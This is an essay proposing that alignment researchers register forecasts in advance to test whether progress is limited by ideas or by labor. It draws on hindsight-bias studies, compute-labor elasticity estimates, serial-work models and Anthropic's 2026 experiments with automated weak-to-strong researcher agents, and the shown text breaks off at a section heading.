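# Registering forecasts in advance to test whether alignment research is limited by ideas or by labor

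## The dispute over what limits alignment research, and why past cases do not settle it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It ranges from experiments on today's language models to theory about systems that would be more capable than their human supervisors.

Alignment researchers disagree about what limits their progress. Some think the field is *idea-limited* (or insight-limited), meaning that extra researchers and computing power bring little progress until somebody finds a missing idea. Others think it is *labor-limited*, meaning that the field already knows plenty of useful directions but lacks the people and computing power to pursue them, so progress rises with the amount of work, whether people or AI agents do it. Each claim could be true of some problems and false of others. Both sides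 argue mostly from past advances, which fit either claim, so it may be worth writing down predictions before adding effort to a project and checking them afterwards.

### Who claims what

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argues against adding people on the grounds that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares sees each skilled newcomer set off in a new direction. He says that the research programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early figures in the field, have no synergy, that adding John Wentworth speeds up neither of them, that Adam Shimi speeds up none of those three, and that Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of the other four. He thinks support staff and a like-minded colleague might make one such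 person about twice as fast. Soares has also tried and failed to get several research leaders to work in the same direction, though he allows that somebody else might manage it. He attributes the problem to there being a huge number of possible approaches, while few people have an intuition worth following and each new intuition leads somewhere different.

He adds a toy model, which he calls crappy. Suppose each of these paths leads to a solution, but only after 30 years of study. Then the solution arrives 30 years after the first person starts, whether one person starts or a hundred do.

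The conclusion depends heavily on each path taking a fixed 30 years, as a reader of Soares's post pointed out. If each path instead has the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, then the first success among *n* independent paths comes after 30/*n* years on average, or 3 years for ten paths. The paths then stack perfectly without anyone cooperating. But if no path can succeed in its first 20 years and the wait after that averages 10, ten paths take 20 + 10/10 = 21 years on average, and Soares is nearly right again. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the 30 years is waiting for luck and how much is steps that have to follow one another, which can't be determined from Soares's list of names.

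David Africa, writing in March 2026 for a team that both funds and does alignment research, is more specific about the shortage. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides the work into four categories: execution of tasks that somebody has already specified, open-ended technical work within a known domain, formalization, and strategic judgment about which directions matter. Formalization means turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a system behaving well only to pass inspection) exactly enough to write a test for it and trust the test. Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this point, and three of the five are explicitly described as lacking the right crisp questions. He thinks AI systems are fast taking over execution, but that as sparring partners for formalization they might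 speed the work up by "something like 2x", with no step change within 18 months. That forecast comes due in September 2027, but it has no measure yet, and Africa says the quantitative evidence on formalization is thin.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, make the opposite complaint. Their April 2026 post, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, says that human researchers are the bottleneck on alignment progress today, because the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. They built AI agents to take over some of that work, and the agents beat the human baseline on one well-specified problem. But they also write that the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals, the tests used to score results.

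This position is closer to Africa's than it looks, because deciding which measurement would show that a model is aligned is a form of formalization. Wen and colleagues and Africa disagree mainly about judgment. Africa expects research taste, the ability to pick productive directions, to be among the last things that machines take over, while Wen and colleagues find it debatable whether their kind of problem needs taste at all or just a diverse enough set of attempts. Africa's own diagnosis also changes with the kind of work. His memo cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the view that smart executors are a key labor shortage in open-ended technical work, and a few paragraphs later for the view that the main bottleneck on alignment is a lack of taste about what to pursue.

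### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters first for how funders spend their money. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued in March 2023 that the field needed more people, citing about 300 alignment researchers in the world against perhaps 100,000 people working on making machine learning more capable. If alignment is labor-limited, that ratio is the problem, and a funder should pay for salaries and compute. But the same essay says that barely anyone is working on the core difficulties, which more hiring would not obviously fix. Africa gives nearly the opposite advice. He would stop paying for implementation capacity and spend heavily on senior people with good taste and on tools that let them direct a lot of automated work.

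Soares's view also affects whether to trade calendar time for labor. In a second toy model, he supposes that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of that work, 900 person-years split into five-year pieces that many people can do in parallel, and the other 100 form four 25-year blocks that adding people does not shorten. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the project fails, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work are done in exchange. Anyone who holds this view should refuse most trades of calendar time for labor, whereas anyone who thinks the work is labor-limited should accept many of them.

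Plans to automate alignment research depend most of all on whether the field is limited by ideas or by labor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith justifies such plans by arguing that AI systems may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and that humans will probably run out of time if safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates three kinds of work by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they check whether the data fit the hypothesis or the proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can mostly just think about it, and humanity has a poor record of reaching agreement that way. He expects automation to go well for empirical alignment research, much of which he counts as normal science, and hopes that a very large amount of it will then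 help with the rest.

Someone who thinks alignment research is limited by ideas could accept all of that and still object that thousands of AI researchers would put their effort into work that was never the bottleneck. The same worry exists outside alignment. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, sketches three cases of how technology might grow once research and development is automated. Growth explodes if there is no binding limit on how far researchers can work in parallel. A soft limit slows the explosion, and a hard limit prevents it. Epoch AI also notes that automation could help in ways other than adding researchers, for instance if each AI system develops better research taste faster than people can.

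### Why past advances fit both claims

Retrospective attribution, which means looking at past advances and asking what produced them, is an unreliable way to settle this dispute, for several separate reasons.

The simplest reason past cases do not settle the dispute is that every advance contains both an idea and a lot of work. General relativity is the standard example of a missing idea, but it also took Einstein years of labor, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had to help him find the geometry. An account of the discovery can emphasize either the idea or the labor. The agents in the Anthropic experiment make the difficulty worse because they both proposed the methods and ran them, so it is hard to tell whether ideas or labor closed the gap. A historian would need to know what the same ideas would have produced with a tenth of the hours, and what the same hours would have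 produced without those ideas, but the historical record contains only the combination that occurred.

People also tend to cite successes and leave out failures. Somebody who thinks that the contributions of talented people add up will mention the Apollo program, and is less likely to mention the X-33 spaceplane, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, or Project Orion, which was to propel a spacecraft with nuclear explosions. Skilled people worked on all three of these projects but did not achieve their goals. Those failures are at least on record, whereas in ordinary research, as Wen and colleagues remark, people publish the final success and skip the promising ideas on which they worked hard and failed. Without the failures, it is impossible to tell how often an approach succeeds. If ten large teams produced important results, that supports the labor-limited claim when twelve large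 teams tried, but hardly supports it when two hundred did. Successes by lone thinkers with a new idea also have to be compared with the number who tried.

People who know how something turned out have trouble judging how likely it was. The classic evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence reporting a different one of the outcomes as what had happened, so three of the four groups got a false ending. Students given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average,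 while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. A false report of a Gurka victory also raised the estimate for that outcome, from 21.3 to 38.4 percent.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and in all 24, students judged an outcome more likely when told it had happened. The mean rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The students' sense of which facts mattered also shifted, which is a bigger problem for judging causes in retrospect. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. People in the dispute about alignment make the same kind of judgment when they decide how much a clever idea, or an extra year of compute, mattered to a result.

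In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. This did not help much, and the mean shift was still 9.2 points. In a further study, he and a colleague collected predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same people to recall what they had predicted. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had happened. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974), a report for the US Navy's research office, argues that people who find no surprises in the past have no reason to revise the rules by which they predict, and so may well face many surprises in the future.

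The evidence for Fischhoff's finding is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat his work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), while Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a gap the size of Fischhoff's, with mean estimates of 60.66 percent under hindsight instructions and 49.54 percent under foresight instructions. But participants who began in hindsight lowered their estimates from 58.85 to 49.22 percent when the experimenters asked them for a foresight judgment, an adjustment that Fischhoff's students could not make. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, the effect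 reversed on two measures. After learning the outcome, people rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, though their memory of their own expectations still moved toward what had happened.

The claim that everything looks inevitable afterwards is therefore too strong. Both the Nixon study and the study that otherwise goes against Fischhoff support a narrower finding, that people misremember what they expected. This is also the easiest problem to fix, since people can write down their expectations in advance and date them. Even without hindsight bias, the record of past cases would still omit failures, and it would still be hard to separate the idea from the work.

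### One dataset, two opposite answers

A statistical study of past research might be better evidence than anecdotes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took this approach to a related question about AI research in general, not alignment. They asked whether AI research would speed up if AI systems supplied abundant cognitive labor, or stall for lack of compute to run experiments. They collected wages, headcounts, compute prices and compute use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

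Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more thought, such as by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and past some point extra labor adds little without more compute. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of each, weighted equally, and then gets a hundred times the labor with no new compute. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, the effort not quite doubles, and no amount of additional labor can raise it past double.

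To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu never look at research results. They look at what firms bought, and assume that each firm chose the cheapest mix that would do the job. That gives an equation in which σ is a slope:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over these years, and firms bought much more of it per employee. The slope of this relationship is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make progress without much new hardware.

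But the models also grew, and an experiment near the frontier in 2024 needed far more compute than one in 2016. So perhaps the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it spends on training. Measuring the input this way adds one term to the equation, the logarithm of training compute. With the same 27 observations, the estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, and more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

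Both calculations describe the same firms, whose spending shifted over the decade from staff to compute. Compute's share of spending grew while its price per unit fell relative to wages, as happens with substitutes. But if compute is priced by the frontier experiment, it was becoming more expensive relative to wages as its share grew, as happens with complements.

Whitfill and Wu then varied the sample and the method, and the gap stayed open every time:

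| Version of the estimate | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result. That description fits the fifth row less well, because a different way of calculating compute prices gives a raw-compute estimate of 0.89, slightly on the complements side of their dividing line.

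The estimates also look more precise than the data justify. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the new term on the right of the equation already accounts for all the compute on the left, leaving prices to explain only headcount.

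Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were the right model, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate moved from one end of the scale to the other. Their equation for research progress also includes a term for whether ideas get harder to find and a penalty for researchers working in parallel. Both are closer to what Soares and his critics are arguing about, but Whitfill and Wu estimate neither. To get better evidence, they plan to run randomized trials, in which they would deliberately change the inputs and observe the effects.

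### The proposal

Forecast registration applies the same idea to alignment research. Before a funder or laboratory adds compute, researchers or AI agents to an alignment project, the people running the project and a group of outside forecasters, including some who hold each rival view, write down what result they expect by a stated date, both with the addition and without it. Each registration also includes resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding afterwards what the result was. Someone with no stake in the project stores the dated forecasts and criteria in a form that nobody can alter. When the time is up, a judge applies the rule and compares each forecast with the result and, where the design allows, compares the project with similar ones that received nothing extra. If the project gained about as much as predicted by the forecasters who think labor is the limit, that is evidence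 for their view; if it gained little despite the extra effort, as their opponents predicted, that is evidence against it. Nobody appears to have run a registry of exactly this kind from start to finish, but other fields have tried its main parts. In preregistration, scientists publicly fix a study's hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. In forecasting tournaments, many people predict the same questions and organizers score them on accuracy.

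## Turning the two claims into forecasts that disagree

A researcher who says that more people wouldn't help much can turn that claim into a forecast by estimating how long a named project would take with its present staff and how long with a specified number of extra people.

### From a claim to an exponent

A power law turns the two durations into a single number:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−λ)

T(1) is the time the project takes with its present effort, and T(n) is the time it takes with n times as much. The exponent λ (lambda) is the *effort elasticity*. If λ is 1, four times the effort finishes the job in a quarter of the time, which is what Soares means by stacking. If λ is 0, the extra effort saves no time, and λ can fall below 0 if the newcomers slow the project down.

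Suppose a funder quadruples the effort on a project that would otherwise take 12 months. Someone who thinks the project is labor-limited might put λ at 0.8 and forecast 12/4^0.8, or about 4.0 months. Someone who thinks it is idea-limited might put λ at 0.1 and forecast 12/4^0.1, or about 10.4 months. Both values of λ are illustrative, but they turn a vague disagreement into forecasts more than six months apart.

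Few people have intuitions about exponents, so it is easier to ask for durations and calculate λ = ln(T(1)/T(n)) / ln(n). A project leader who expects a fourfold team to need six months instead of twelve has a λ of 0.5. If the same leader expects a sixteenfold team to need five months, λ over that range is only 0.32, so a single exponent doesn't describe what the leader believes.

Economists who model AI research use a closely related exponent. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, and a λ below 1 reflects the penalty for working in parallel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Neither paper spells out the link to the formula above, but it takes only one step.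 If n times the effort multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ and the total progress required stays the same, the time falls by a factor of n^λ. This holds even if ideas get harder to find along the way, since that slows large and small teams at the same stages. But "effort" in those equations combines labor and compute, so adding only labor will produce a lower exponent for reasons unrelated to ideas.

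### Work that has to happen in sequence

The power law implausibly implies that enough people can finish any project arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, make this objection to the standard growth model. Infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite software progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers to the team would not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

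A formula with a fixed serial part S captures this. It has the same form as Amdahl's law in parallel computing:

T(n) = S + (T(1) − S)/n

If 9 of the 12 months are serial, four times the effort gives 9 + 3/4 = 9.75 months, and no amount of effort brings the total below 9.

In Soares's argument, S is the time one person needs to follow an intuition to its end, with each step depending on the one before. His toy model takes the extreme case, where all 30 years are serial. He also suggests that a workable path might become visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier paths, which would add a generation to S. For Trammell, S comes from computations within training runs that must wait for earlier computations. More compute lets a laboratory run more of these sequences side by side, but shortening any one of them takes better technology, such as faster chips.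 Faster chips would do little to shorten Soares's version of S, so a forecaster who relies on a serial part should say what it consists of.

One forecast isn't enough to distinguish the two formulas. With λ at 0.1 and S at 9.9 months, both give about 10.4 months for a fourfold effort. For a sixteenfold effort, the λ formula gives 9.1 months and the S formula gives 10.0, and for a hundredfold effort they give 7.6 and 9.9. People who can add effort at two levels should register a forecast for each.

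### Why a lottery for ideas looks like labor

A high λ does not mean that alignment research is labor-limited, nor does a low λ or a large S mean that it is idea-limited.

Suppose that a project is stuck until somebody has a particular idea, and that each person looking for it has the same small chance of finding it in any given week. Four times as many searchers will then find it in a quarter of the time on average, so λ is 1. The forecast "labor-limited, about four months" will look nearly right and "idea-limited, about ten months" will look badly wrong, even though the project was held up only by a missing idea.

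It therefore helps to separate three hypotheses instead of two. The split and the figures below are invented for illustration. Under each hypothesis, the project takes 12 months on average with its current staff.

- **Steady work.** The team knows what to do, and all 12 months are execution that more people can share.
- **Idea lottery.** The team spends 9 months on average looking for a key idea and 3 months executing it. Every added searcher is another ticket in the lottery.
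- **Scarce ideas.** The project has the same 9 months of waiting and 3 of execution, but added searchers don't bring the idea any sooner. Perhaps only a few people could have it, or it depends on a discovery elsewhere, or the newcomers go off after ideas of their own, as Soares says they do.

With four times the labor, steady work takes 12/4 = 3 months, and the lottery also takes 9/4 + 3/4 = 3 months. If ideas are scarce, the project takes 9 + 3/4 = 9.75 months, the same as in the serial formula, because the wait now takes the place of S. The average time can therefore show whether ideas are scarce, but it cannot distinguish steady work from a lottery.

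### Spread and shape

Finishing times vary less in steady work than in a lottery. Suppose the steady job has 25 pieces, which the team does one after another, and each takes a random time with the same average. Good and bad luck mostly cancel, so with quadrupled labor about eight teams in ten finish between 2.3 and 3.8 months. In the lottery, the average is the same, but one team in ten finishes within a month and another one in ten is still at work after 5.9 months. If ideas are scarce, the spread depends on where the ideas come from. Teams that are all waiting for the same outside discovery will finish late and close together, whereas teams that each depend on a sudden insight from their own leader will finish far apart.

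The spread in finishing times is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because teams also differ in skill, which makes the finishing times of steady work vary too. Finishing times vary even more when the ideas a project needs are unequal in size. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an AI takeoff in which ideas arrive at random and each one speeds up the search for the next. For a given average waiting time, the outcome is most predictable when all the ideas are the same size. A project that needs a dozen equal ideas could therefore look much like steady work, while one that needs a big idea and eleven small ones would be less predictable.

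Another test needs only one team. In a pure lottery, time already spent searching doesn't change the expected wait, so a team that has searched for six months without success still has 9 months left on average, just as it did at the start. A team six months into steady work has about 6 months left. Forecasters who update their estimates halfway through, using only the time that has passed, should therefore move them in different directions depending on which hypothesis they hold.

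Historical records are hard to use for this. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examined 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The waiting times fit a constant 1 percent chance of success per year, or an average wait of 100 years, but three other distributions, including the lognormal, fit about as well. The number of mathematicians had also grown roughly exponentially, which largely hid the true distribution, and the list probably left out many conjectures that had taken only years or a few decades to settle. Recording the effort and start date of every project in advance avoids the last two problems, though probably not the shortage of data.

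The remaining clue is the shape of progress. Steady work should move a project's main measure a little every week, whereas a missing idea should leave it flat until a sudden jump. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Its progress is unusually well documented publicly, though it concerns AI capabilities and not alignment. Since May 2024, contestants have brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, an average cut of about 4.4 percent per record. Muon, a new method for updating the model's weights, cut the time by 21 percent at once, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, about as much as five average records combined.

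This looks like steady work with an occasional large gain, but the size of a gain is an unreliable measure of the idea behind it. One of the deeper contributions, which added connections between distant layers of the model, brought an 8 percent improvement on the day. That figure understates its value, because later contestants kept building on it. A jump also doesn't have to come from an idea. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI agents to produce jumps whenever a stronger model comes out and quickly finds all the improvements within its reach. They think total progress will look smooth anyway, partly because laboratories release models so often. A forecast about the shape of progress therefore needs a measure of the individual project, taken at least weekly, and a record of the date of every change of model.

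### Handing over the idea

The funder can also separate the lottery from steady work by giving one team the candidate key idea instead of more people. If the project is steady work, the team already knew what to do, so it still needs about 12 months. If the project was held up for lack of the idea, the team skips the 9-month wait and needs only the 3 months of execution. The table gives the predictions, which follow from the invented example above.

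| What the team gets | Steady work | Idea lottery | Scarce ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Four times the labor | 3 months | 3 months | 9.75 months |
| The key idea | About 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both | 3 months | 0.75 months | 0.75 months |
| More compute for experiments | Faster if people are waiting for experiments to run | Faster if people find the idea by testing many candidates | No shorter wait; execution may be faster |

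Testing both extra labor and a supplied idea distinguishes all three hypotheses, while either test alone leaves two of them with the same prediction. If research is steady work, only extra labor speeds it up. If it is a lottery, either addition does. If ideas are scarce, only the supplied idea makes much difference. If neither addition helps, the project may consist of serial steps or lack compute, or the idea may have been the wrong one.

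That last possibility is the main weakness of the comparison, since people usually learn which idea was the key one only after it has worked. If a team given the idea finishes in 3 months while similar teams take 12, the idea evidently mattered. But if that team also takes 12, the project may be steady work, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong idea. The experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by using a problem whose solution another group has found but not yet published, so that the experimenter knows the idea works and the team doesn't. For open problems, it would help to give another team a plausible idea that nobody expects to be the key, because some teams may speed up merely from being given a direction.

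An idea can also come with much of the labor already done. One sentence suggesting that a team orthogonalize its weight updates, which is roughly what Muon does, would be close to a pure idea. Muon's tuned code would also include the work of making the idea fast and checking it. A team that received the code would save time even if progress depended on steady work, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the project had been held up by the lack of an idea. The registration should therefore include the exact text or files the team will get.

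### Compute is not labor

Adding people to a project can also help little because they lack the compute to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats labor and compute as separate inputs in a model of how AI systems might speed up AI research. In the version with bottlenecks, researchers improve on existing algorithms using human labor, the capabilities of existing AI systems and two kinds of compute. *Experimental compute* runs the experiments, and *inference compute* runs the AI systems that act as researchers.

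An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities can change as a laboratory adds inputs. If it keeps adding inference compute to run AI agents that can do only part of the research process, perhaps because they lack taste, human labor becomes the bottleneck and each additional agent adds less to output. If it adds agents but no experimental compute, and the two are strong complements, the shortage of experiments limits what the agents can do.

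Adding people without adding compute can make the measured λ much lower than the true one. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose, for illustration, that salaries are also a third of an alignment project's costs and that this share stays constant. Quadrupling the staff without adding compute then multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, so the 12-month project takes 7.6 months even if its true λ is 1. Someone who looked only at headcount would calculate a λ of 0.33 and might wrongly blame a shortage of ideas.

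Adding a small amount of labor is a poor way to find out whether compute puts a hard limit on progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30 times, because compute would hold them back. That ceiling corresponds to giving labor and compute roughly equal weight. With the same weights, four times the labor yields 1.9 times the effort, whereas a formula with no ceiling yields 2.0. No realistic test on a single project could detect that difference, so an experiment that quadruples a team can't show what would happen with a thousand times as many AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle the question either, because they are consistent with labor and compute being either substitutes or complements.

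The best remedy would be to give teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, which Cunningham and colleagues recommend but call expensive. To reduce the cost, they suggest using AI labor instead of people or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The managers' answers are conditional forecasts that are easy to compare. A manager who answers 1.1 times, 1.1 times and 1.9 times thinks that more researchers would help little without more compute, and vice versa. A manager who thinks an idea is missing, and that more researchers won't find it, should answer close to 1 all three times. Only the question about doubling both clearly separates these views, so a registry with only the question about people will confuse a shortage of compute with a shortage of ideas.

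More experimental compute can also help researchers find ideas. The draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares innovation to a search over a landscape. If the landscape has no structure, every candidate is an independent random draw, so thinking harder doesn't help and progress depends on how many candidates people can test. If it has structure, clever searchers can work out where to look. In the random case, testing more candidates takes compute, so adding people without compute would make ideas look scarce. This doesn't establish which input is scarce in practice. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the bottleneck model write that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

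### What counts as labor when the workers are AI agents

Much of the labor that laboratories could add to alignment projects in 2026 is AI agents, which supply ideas as well as work, as they did in the Anthropic experiment. If a laboratory quadruples its agents and finishes in 3 months, the agents may have done the work four times as fast or produced the idea four times as soon.

Agents are also harder to count than people. Trammell notes that copies of one model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. In the terms used above, a hundred copies that all try the same approaches hold close to a single lottery ticket. A research problem that is a lottery for a varied group of people could therefore be a case of scarce ideas for a swarm of identical agents. Tadepalli has a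 different objection to treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which he finds implausible.

Cunningham and Shetty turn a similar thought into a formula. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree, where people can reach every apple but agents can reach only those below a certain height. If agents can reach a share h of the apples, then

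apples remaining = h · e^(−a−b) + (1 − h) · e^(−a)

where a is the picking that people have done and b the picking that agents have done, each weighted by how fast they work. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for the height, which has nothing to do with the effort elasticity.) The agents' work, b, doesn't appear in the term for the high apples, so for those apples more agents bring nothing at all. Cunningham and Shetty put what an agent could add to a well-studied optimization problem in March 2026 at about a week of professional labor, or, on a looser reading later in the same essay, about a month. But running the agent twice does not give two weeks of labor, because the low apples are already gone. An estimate of λ for agents therefore depends on whether somebody has already let agents loose on the problem.

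The apple model also complicates the supplied-idea comparison. Suppose that agents can reach 60 percent of the apples. If they pick all they can from an untouched tree, 40 percent remain. If people first pick half of the apples at every height, the agents leave only 20 percent, but they have picked 30 percent of the apples themselves instead of 60. So agents that receive a good human idea should reach a higher final score even if the idea only raised the score directly and put no new improvements within their reach. To find out whether the idea helped the agents make new improvements, the experimenter has to measure how much it achieves without further agent work and subtract that from the agents' final score.

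A forecast about agents therefore has to define labor more precisely than a forecast about people would. It should specify the model version, the software around it, the number of agent-hours, and whether agents have already worked on the problem. It also has to distinguish compute for experiments from compute for running agents, because a grant for "compute" can buy either, and forecasters may make different assumptions about which is meant. OpenAI reported in July 2026, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which is the second kind, had grown 100-fold in six months.

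Most importantly, the forecast should say whether the added agents may choose their own directions. "Four times the agent-hours, working only on the six directions in the attached list, with the same experimental compute" describes added labor fairly well. Without the restriction to the list, it describes added labor and added ideas together. Some of the 2026 experiments with automated researchers have already varied whether agents receive directions. Varying this can separate the three hypotheses even when nobody knows the key idea. In the 12-month example, quadrupling agents that stick to the list cuts the time to 3 months if the problem needs steady work, but only to 9.75 months if either kind of idea is missing, because no direction on the list contains the idea and the original team has to find it unaided. Quadrupling agents that can propose their own directions also cuts the time to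 3 months in the lottery case, provided that they don't all think alike. The comparison fails if the restricted agents go beyond their list without anyone noticing, so somebody needs to log what they tried.

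## Two experiments with automated researchers, read as tests

Researchers at Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 that varied whether AI agents received a starting research direction. In the April experiment, agents with directions did much better than agents without. In the August experiment, directions made no difference. Neither team set out to test what limits alignment research, and neither reports any forecasts made beforehand. But both experiments include comparisons whose results should differ depending on whether progress comes from steady work, from ideas found by chance that more searching finds sooner, or from ideas that more searching doesn't bring any sooner.

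### April: nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, marks which response in each pair of chat responses is better, and it is often wrong. A stronger model, the student, trains on those marks. The task is to find a training method that makes the student do nearly as well as if the marks were correct.

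The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct marks − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct marks is right 80 percent. If the student learns from the weak teacher instead and is right 75 percent of the time, it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 0.75.

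Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the marks the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, the code for the human baselines, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its submissions. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

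If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started from the researchers' code. Adding a lot of agent work helped on this problem, but nobody knows what seven times as many human hours would have achieved. Wen and colleagues report results only for teams of nine, so no one can calculate an effort elasticity (λ) from their data.

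The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent got a different starting point. In his newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the researchers, who call these directions "very ambiguous and short" and give the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (getting a model to use what it already knows without any labels). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to another agent and reweighting the training data to a third. The undirected team got no such suggestions. The directed team improved faster and finished higher, though the undirected team still reached almost three times the human PGR, which would be a little under 0.7.

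Wen and colleagues think the undirected agents did worse because they all had the same ideas. They had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one team of each kind. If a second undirected team had started with better ideas, the gap might have been much smaller.

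More detailed guidance seems to have made the agents do worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, and the agents made much less progress than with vague directions. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed workflow also did worse than none, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had run a small test of whether an idea's premise held. The team did not validate either observation at full scale.

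### How much of the 0.97 survived

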